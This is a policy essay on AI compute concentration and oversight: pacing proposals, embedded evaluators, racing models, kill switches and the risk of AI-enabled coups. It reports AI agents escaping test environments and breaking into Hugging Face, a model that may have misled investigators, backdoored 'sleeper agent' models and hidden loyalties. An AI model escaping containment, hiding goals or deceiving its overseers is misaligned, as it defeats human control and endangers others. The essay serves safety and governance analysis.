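A single country could start to slow AI development without a treaty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each frontier AI company. The government could block the release, internal use or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

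Amodei also announced in November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports its results for the delay and the waiting periods. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the group's model with superintelligence as the end point. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a different policy, which would let companies use no more than 15 per cent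 of their compute to make AI more capable.

| Measure | Milestone it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
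| 15 per cent cap on capabilities research | Rapid, AI-driven progress | About a year |

The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff and AI agents can keep improving the training method, so the run should be better when it starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new AI model, and each late release also delays the next one. Even so, researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

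These figures are medians from very wide ranges. Gould and Bostock's results are not independent support because they come from the same model of AI progress. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

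The 15 per cent cap would require much more of companies. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that starts with 64 per cent of its compute in capabilities research. If it had as much compute as OpenAI, 1.74 million H100e, the cap would cut the amount used for that research from about 1.1 million H100e to 260,000. The company could use the rest to serve customers or study safety. It would have to log every job on its chips, and auditors would check how it classified each job.

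Safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research, and a company under pressure would have reason to mislabel its work. In a fuller version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that strong audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, about 100,000 H100e could still be misclassified.

Waiting periods need similar audits, because a company could secretly run its newest model on chips that nobody checks. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore recommends audited reports as the first step towards almost any slowdown. Such reports would also help to answer Leicht's complaint, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), that nobody has defined what "pacing" AI would involve. That criticism applies to the staff letter, whose signatories asked only for tools,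 but less to a 60-day wait or a 15 per cent cap.

### Regulatory capture and China

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a charge that a leading company wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He made the same complaint about a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, arguing that it would give well-funded laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm they cause, instead of government approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

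The charge has some force against compulsory audits, which cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. It is weaker against the waiting period, which mostly holds back the company with the best model, currently Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted a law to shield it would probably ask for the opposite. Liability is useful, but it works mainly after the harm, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

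The harder objection is that China could catch up. The best open-weight Chinese model is about three months behind the public American frontier, and a 60-day wait might delay superintelligence by four months. The comparison is rough, because American companies also have stronger private models and the delay would build up gradually. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. How much it would slow China depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on American models and methods. Amodei would also tighten controls on chips.

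Other critics think the plan is much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing down slightly while driving through thick fog near a cliff. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and then negotiations with China, because making superintelligence safe could take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he calls the 14-day wait only a small first step. By the group's own estimates, the current measures gain weeks at most, so they are probably most useful as practice for stricter ones.

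### Pooling chips in one project

Some proposals would replace competing companies with a joint project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Belfield prefers a partnership between companies and governments, led by the United States and its allies, alongside an international agency for inspections. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further in 2023, proposing a multinational consortium, MAGIC, that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

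A merged project with the 6.1 million H100e of the five leading developers would have 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. A 3.5-fold increase is equivalent to more than ten months of growth in the compute for frontier training runs. The project could use its size to reach new abilities sooner. Supporters reply that it could also go slowly, because its members would no longer be racing one another.

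That reply depends on what happens outside the project. A national project would still have foreign rivals and might make them work faster. A worldwide consortium would have to stop everyone else from training large models, so it would need the same registries and inspectors as a treaty that caps training. Scher and colleagues treat the consortium and the treaty as compatible, and suggest a carefully monitored global project as one of the conditions for eventually lifting their ban.

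Members would also have to agree on who controls the chips. CERN, the European physics laboratory that often serves as the model, gives each member state one vote. The United States hosts about 72 per cent of AI compute and is unlikely to accept the same vote as a country with almost none. If votes were allocated in proportion to compute, however, the United States could pass any simple-majority decision alone.

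A higher threshold would give smaller members some influence. The International Monetary Fund requires 85 per cent of votes for its most important decisions. Under that rule, the United States could block a decision but could not take one alone, and even with China's 10 per cent it would need a third member. However, the project might struggle to act quickly in an emergency.

### Public computing and competition remedies

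By contrast, proposals to spread computing power aim to let more people build and study AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes two public programmes that share computing power with researchers: the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC, which funds supercomputers in Europe. The European Commission also plans up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, paid for with public and private money.

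| Facility or fleet | Approximate size (H100e) | Relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine in Germany | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Five planned European gigafactories | 1.25 million | 72% |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 100% |

The gigafactory figure assumes that each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's Blackwell is. Even if all five gigafactories existed today, their combined computing power would be less than OpenAI had a year ago. JUPITER could train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about four months at 40 per cent utilisation, but only if every other user, including climate scientists and physicists, gave up the machine.

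Public computing is too small to compete with OpenAI, but it can still be useful because researchers need far less computing power to test other people's models. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that universities should have enough capacity to check companies' claims without depending on those companies. Cloud credits from a company can steer researchers towards topics that suit its products. The American programme does not fully avoid this problem, since Microsoft and Nvidia donated some of the resources for its pilot.

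Competition authorities can try to loosen the ties between cloud companies and AI developers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A Federal Trade Commission staff report in January 2025 found that such deals could require developers to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. Authorities could ban exclusive contracts, make it cheaper to switch providers or force a cloud company to sell its stake in a developer.

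Forcing a large company to sell its stakes in AI developers can backfire. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the Department of Justice at first asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a sale would make it harder for the company to raise money and compete. The department dropped the demand in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice of new investments. Rules against exclusive deals carry less risk, because the developer keeps its funding and can rent chips elsewhere.

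Neither remedy increases the supply of chips. If OpenAI moved half of its work from Microsoft to Oracle, the cloud market would be less concentrated, but OpenAI would use as much compute as before. Marciniak also notes that customers may see several competing models that all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. Competition remedies therefore do more to strengthen developers' bargaining power than to help universities or start-ups that cannot afford the chips from any provider.

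### Where the proposals conflict

A cap is easier to enforce when few people hold the chips. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would fill 200 sites of 100,000 each, or 20,000 sites of 1,000 each. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, so monitoring 200 sites looks manageable, while 20,000 looks like too many. Barnett warns that a wide spread of AI hardware might be impossible to reverse. A government can hand out chips later if it decides a cap is unnecessary, but it cannot easily collect them again.

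However, spreading access does not require spreading chips. A thousand university teams could share one large, declared data centre over the internet, and inspectors would have only one site to visit. Under the draft treaty, owners of small clusters may similarly have to move their chips to a monitored site, where they can still use them remotely. A European gigafactory would also be easy to find and inspect, although it would give another group of governments a say over the rules.

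The sharper conflict is over what researchers may do with their access. In 2022 an international group of academics trained the open model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer with roughly 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Under the draft treaty, they would have needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could have used only training methods on an approved list. A training run on JUPITER would reach the threshold for the outright ban in about 29 hours. A university could still study existing models, but it could not publish a better way to train general models, which is the kind of work many supporters of public computing want to encourage.

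Pooling conflicts with competition policy because it would merge companies that antitrust authorities want to keep separate. A voluntary slowdown could also violate antitrust law if competitors agreed among themselves to delay their products. A waiting period required by law would avoid that problem because the government would impose it on all of them. Slowing and spreading can support each other, because under the 15 per cent cap much of the compute that companies took away from their own research would go to customers.

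Public computing is still too small to make much difference to a future cap. JUPITER has about 0.1 per cent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, and the five gigafactories would have the equivalent of about 6 per cent. Commercial sales put far more chips in new places. A government that wants to keep the option of a cap would gain more from recording where those chips go than from withholding computers from universities.

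## How concentration could make safety oversight easier

There are several arguments that concentration helps safety oversight, some much stronger than others. With fewer developers, inspectors have fewer places to visit and an agreement needs fewer signatures. Companies may race less, and each may have more money for safety and security. If something goes wrong, fewer people have to act to stop it.

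### Inspecting a company from inside

Inspectors can visit a few large data centres more easily than many small ones, but a visit reveals little about how a model behaves or how staff respond to warnings. To learn that, inspectors need to work inside the company that trains the model.

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research looks for models working covertly against their developers, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage is too late. Such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because the problem arose much earlier in the development of OpenAI's agents. Companies also use models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could tamper with its successor then. A model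 may also recognise that it is being tested.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with tools similar to those its own risk assessors use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, but it decides whether a passage falls into one.

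These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's review of the company's August assessment. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review, though it redacted nothing.

Anthropic redacted much more of METR's November study of its research. It told METR it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important evidence it had to omit. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

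OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The main terms appear in the organisations' announcements and in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
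| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, do not let OpenAI redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

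Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. It pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model and the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, but the public report can discuss only released models. That limit on the public report is a serious gap, since some of the worst failures may happen during internal use.

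Altman had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. By 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, perhaps too much to reach a conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

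All of this access depends on the companies' consent. In September, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

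Anthropic compares the METR team to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot remove them. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A legal right of access would answer much of Gyges's objection. Without one, concentration may weaken the evaluators. If one of only five frontier developers withdraws its permission, an evaluator loses access to a fifth of the field, so evaluators have a reason to avoid offending any developer.

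Nobody could place evaluators at hundreds of companies. Six evaluators at each of five developers would take 30 people, but the same number at each of 300 developers would take 1,800. The European Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, enough for six companies. Qualified people already seem to be scarce, since METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

A small field also lets one team use the same methods at every developer. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models and private information about how it monitored them. The companies approved which private information METR could disclose. A regulator of 300 developers would probably have to rely on written reports and occasional checks.

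However, concentration does not reduce the oversight work inside each company. Anthropic had computing power equivalent to about 1.2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, or roughly 200,000 for each of the six METR staff. The staff will have to choose which training runs to examine and rely on Anthropic's own monitoring for the rest.

### Agreements with fewer parties

Suppose that a safety agreement needs everyone's consent, and that each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting. Five companies would all accept with probability

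0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 59 per cent.

For 20 companies the figure is 12 per cent, and for 100 it is about one in 38,000. Real companies do not decide independently, because each is more willing to accept a burden if its rivals accept it too. Such mutual acceptance helps any agreement, but it is easier to arrange among five companies that can watch one another.

The frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI have already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The difference between METR's access at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI shows how loosely companies could interpret the same pledge. Each member of a small group also has more power to wreck an agreement, because one holdout among five developers could set the pace for the rest, while one among 300 small developers may not matter.

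Competition law is another obstacle. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. His support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A joint decision to delay products looks more like a cartel when the companies are fewer and larger.

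Companies can also reach an agreement without their governments reaching one. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates all belong to American companies, so a deal among them would leave out the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. A treaty between the United States and China could cover most of the world's AI compute, but it would fail if either country refused to sign. Distrust between the parties can matter as much as their number.

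### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes this point mathematically. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

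Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose both have chosen a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e = 0.5 to the team, so the expected gain is

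0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

But the team already had a 50 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins, the cut raises the probability of disaster by 0.01. The expected loss is therefore also 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

With five teams at the same safety level, the gain from a small cut is still 0.005. Each team now has only a 20 per cent chance of winning, so the loss is just 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Every team cuts further, until safety reaches 0.2 and the risk is 80 per cent. A team in a crowded field is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the dangers of its own shortcuts. The general result is

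s = µ ÷ (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. Since e and n are multiplied together, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Merging many mild competitors into two bitter ones could therefore achieve nothing.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster, with the figure for two teams first and for five teams second:

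| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 4, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50%, 80% | 0%, 60% | 0%, 0% |
| Its own capability | 67%, 83% | 56%, 72% | 4.7%, 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 67%, 83% | 42%, 67% | 12%, 27% |

Two teams are safer than five in most of the table. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Five teams are then slightly safer, because only weak teams find it worthwhile to cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge in most circumstances.

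In the model, knowing more about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous, and the race is safest when nobody knows anything about them. Anthropic's redactions may therefore have a safety justification as well as a commercial one. Evaluators could limit the danger by publishing what they learn about precautions while withholding details that reveal how far ahead a company is. But this would also give the company an excuse to remove embarrassing evidence.

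When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the next team, Δ:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

The effect of a merger on safety therefore depends on which companies merge. Suppose that e = 1 and three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4. The leader can adopt a safety level of only 0.1 without falling behind. If it merges with the second team and still has a capability of 1.0, its lead grows to 0.6 and its safety level rises too. But if the two followers merge and reach 1.0 by pooling their chips, the lead disappears and safety falls to zero. Two or three close rivals may therefore race harder than a dozen companies with one far ahead.

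### How real companies differ from the model

Frontier developers are probably closest to the case in which everyone's capability is known, because customers can compare their public models. But each developer still hides its strongest internal models, so rivals know only roughly how large the lead is.

The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, and a developer well behind the leader could make a similar mistake. If each developer independently had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 10 per cent with two developers and about 23 per cent with five. This assumption therefore leads the model to understate the case for fewer developers.

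The model also assumes that the race has a single finish line. Real companies release one AI system after another, so they can learn from small accidents, and customers or courts can punish a careless company. Safety work can also make a product more useful instead of slowing it down. These differences make racing less dangerous than it is in the model.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a team can always make its AI safe by giving up speed. In the model, a single team has no reason to neglect safety, so the risk is zero. A real monopolist would also be free of competitive pressure, but it might not know how to control its AI, however long it waited. It might also underestimate the danger, or accept a risk that falls mostly on other people.

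### More money for safety and security

Some safety costs are nearly the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose, for illustration, that protecting a model's weights from foreign spies costs each company $1 billion a year, and that the whole industry earns $20 billion. Two equal companies would each spend a tenth of their revenue on security, while 20 equal companies would have to spend all of it. A concentrated industry also has fewer sets of weights for spies to steal, though each set is likely to be more valuable.

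Developers with more money do not necessarily spend it well. OpenAI was the largest user of compute among the five leading developers at the end of 2025, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources towards safety in August, after the break-in. It could probably have afforded to do so earlier. Comparing OpenAI with smaller developers is not entirely fair, because it has some of the most capable models to control and discloses many of its incidents.

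Fewer competitors could also weaken the pressure to spend on safety, since customers who dislike a company's safety record have fewer alternatives. Developers also cannot easily use their wealth to fund independent inspection. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI for its pilot, and Anthropic argues that evaluators should not depend financially on the companies they examine. If evaluators follow that rule, governments or donors will have to pay them.

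### Stopping quickly

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model reached the public internet from a training environment that was supposed to keep it offline. A monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the model first got online, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, so staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

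OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and stopped running them with tools. TechSpot reports that the company would restart only after testing its fixes and trying to break them. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run. This was its second slowdown in two months, after a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning in August.

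OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's new safeguards. Training now runs without live internet access, and monitors automatically stop a job if they detect that a model has got online. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

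Had such a system been working on 20 September, and had the staff member ordered a halt on acknowledging the alert, the model would have been online for

12 minutes + 3 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 16 minutes,

compared with about 162 minutes in the actual incident. But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. They do not include the time needed to notice a problem or decide that it is serious, and an automatic stop had already failed once.

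Concentration helps oversight because one company's decision can halt a large share of frontier research. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28 per cent of the compute used by the five leading developers. Its September pause affected a smaller share because the company continued to serve customers. The pause also did not bind its rivals, and a longer one would have given them time to catch up. A government order to all five would avoid that problem, and embedded evaluators could check that each had obeyed. Gyges quotes Amodei calling such evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down.

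American governments are considering such powers. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave control of the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill in September. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works.

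Stopping a released model is harder than stopping a training run. As Stan notes, large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them. A sudden shutdown could also harm hospitals or banks that use the model, which makes officials less likely to order one on weak evidence.

No company can switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best public closed models, so regulators who discover a dangerous ability in a newly released closed model may have only that long before anyone can download a similar model. They would have longer if embedded evaluators found the ability before the company released the model.

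## How concentration could weaken oversight and help a few seize power

Embedded evaluators and emergency stops work only while the people who control the chips accept them. A small group of executives or officials with enough AI might be able to refuse them. Concentration could also weaken oversight in less dramatic ways, since researchers and governments may come to depend on the companies they are supposed to check, and those companies can use their strongest models in private.

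### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people. Soldiers must carry out a coup, officials must run the country afterwards, and workers must keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

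Officials and employees can restrain their leaders by refusing to cooperate, and AI that could do their jobs would remove much of this protection. A president could replace officers and civil servants who have doubts with systems that obey any order, and a chief executive could do without engineers who might object or talk to the press. OpenAI's staff were able to force Sam Altman's return in 2023 because the company could not operate without them.

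The number of chips would limit the size of such a workforce. A model with 400 billion weights needs about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to write a million tokens, roughly a day's output for one copy. An H100 that achieves a tenth of its rated 8-bit speed performs about 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a day, so it could run

(1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ÷ (8 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 21 copies.

The model size and the one-tenth figure are only illustrative. On these assumptions, OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 would be enough for about 37 million copies, and Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI would be enough for a little over 110,000. By comparison, the American federal government has roughly two million civilian employees.

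These numbers matter only if the copies are good enough to replace people, and today's models still need a lot of human help with research. The copies also cannot arrest anyone or hold a city without robots or drones. The nearer danger is probably in computer-based work such as surveillance, hacking and propaganda.

AI systems with hidden loyalties would give opponents less warning, and so less time to organise, than a leader who openly replaced the army with obedient machines. Someone at an AI developer could train a model to behave normally in tests while secretly serving one person, and government departments and armed forces might then buy it. Davidson and colleagues add that such a model could pass its loyalty on to its successors if it helped build them. A few disloyal military systems might be enough for a coup, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other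 forces did not intervene.

No commercial model is known to have such a loyalty, but experiments show that parts of the idea work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's hidden aim. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's weights and training data as well as question it, while the fourth could only send it questions.

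Four teams are too few to prove much, but a government that buys access to a closed model is usually in the same position as the team that failed. If most departments use the same supplier, one compromised model could reach all of them.

A group might not need to hide anything if it alone could use the best AI for planning, weapons design and cyber-attacks. Only a developer with a very large stock of chips can train such an AI and run many copies of it. Automated research could also turn a small lead into a large one. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

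Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and to let outside auditors check the models for hidden loyalties. They also recommend better internal security, which would make it harder for an employee to tamper with a model. They want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies and to disclose how they use AI internally. They want governments to buy from more than one supplier and to require military AI to obey the law.

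Several of these measures need the consent of the people they would restrain. Developers already switch off some safeguards for testing, so a chief executive could order a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests. A head of state could dismiss an auditor. The measures are probably easier to adopt now, while nobody knows who will be ahead, than after one group has a decisive advantage.

### One Western project or several

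The danger of a coup counts against merging the leading developers. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) concludes, with a good deal of doubt, that merging them into a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.)

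When there are several AI projects, each has rivals with the expertise to recognise wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. They also compete for customers, which gives many people access to strong AI. A single project could keep its best systems to itself without losing business. It would probably also work more closely with the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five, and this would make the project and the government less independent of each other as centres of power.

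A government could try to recreate these limits by letting many companies sell access to the project's models, or by barring the project from political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson expect such rules to be weaker than competition. Once the project is powerful enough, it may be able to ignore a rule without losing anything, whereas a company loses money if it ignores its competitors.

The safety benefits of a merger are uncertain. Regulation might reduce racing among Western companies without a merger, and China might merge its own developers in response to one. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would also be hard to slow down.

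Whether a merger would make models' weights safer depends on how much harder spies would try to steal them. Suppose that spies have a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights of each of five companies. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41 per cent.

A merger would make theft less likely unless heavier attacks raised the single project's risk of theft above 41 per cent. But a successful thief would get the most advanced model in the West, whereas robbing one of five separate companies may yield only the weakest of the five companies' models.

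Spreading AI development across several projects also spreads dangerous abilities, and Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would probably reduce this risk. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which danger is greater. People who mainly fear losing control of AI, or a terrorist with a stolen model, have more reason to accept a single project than people who mainly fear a dictator.

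A compromise would be to let many people use strong models while only a few organisations hold the weights. That would spread the benefits without giving everyone a copy to misuse. But those organisations could still withdraw access, or keep a better model for themselves.

### Researchers who depend on the companies they study

Competition and regulation work better if independent researchers can examine the leading models, but this has become much harder. In 2012 a University of Toronto team used two gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that helped start the deep-learning boom. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied about 171,000 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that the presence of large companies and elite universities had grown since 2012, while that of less prestigious universities had shrunk.

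Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that purely academic teams had become rarer in the research that needs the most computing power, especially on large language models. Academics were increasingly working with open models that companies had trained. The paper warned that universities would scrutinise advanced AI less as a result.

The divide was still growing when the paper appeared. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, up from 60 per cent the year before.

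Even studying a finished model can now cost more than a university could easily pay. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They used about $400,000 of AI services in six days to analyse records far too long for three people to read. OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the credits for free.

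The investigators also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the evidence. Sol made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They checked samples of its work by hand but acknowledged that they had to trust much of the rest.

Marciniak argues that a company's private rules pose the greatest risk to people's rights when its service is important and hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. A safety researcher's access to a closed frontier model meets all four conditions to some extent. The company can limit the research through its terms of service and can end a project by suspending the researcher's account.

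Open-weight models give researchers a way around this, because a university can study them without anyone's permission. Much useful safety research needs even less computing. But researchers cannot learn what a closed model did by studying an open one, and about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Governments as regulators and customers

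Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how it might happen. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 influence over academics. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. These are informed opinions, not measurements of how often company influence changes a law.

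California's legislative history is more direct evidence. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut down their models. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, has neither requirement. Newsom may have had his own reasons for the veto, and the companies did not prevent regulation altogether, but the final law is much closer to what they could accept.

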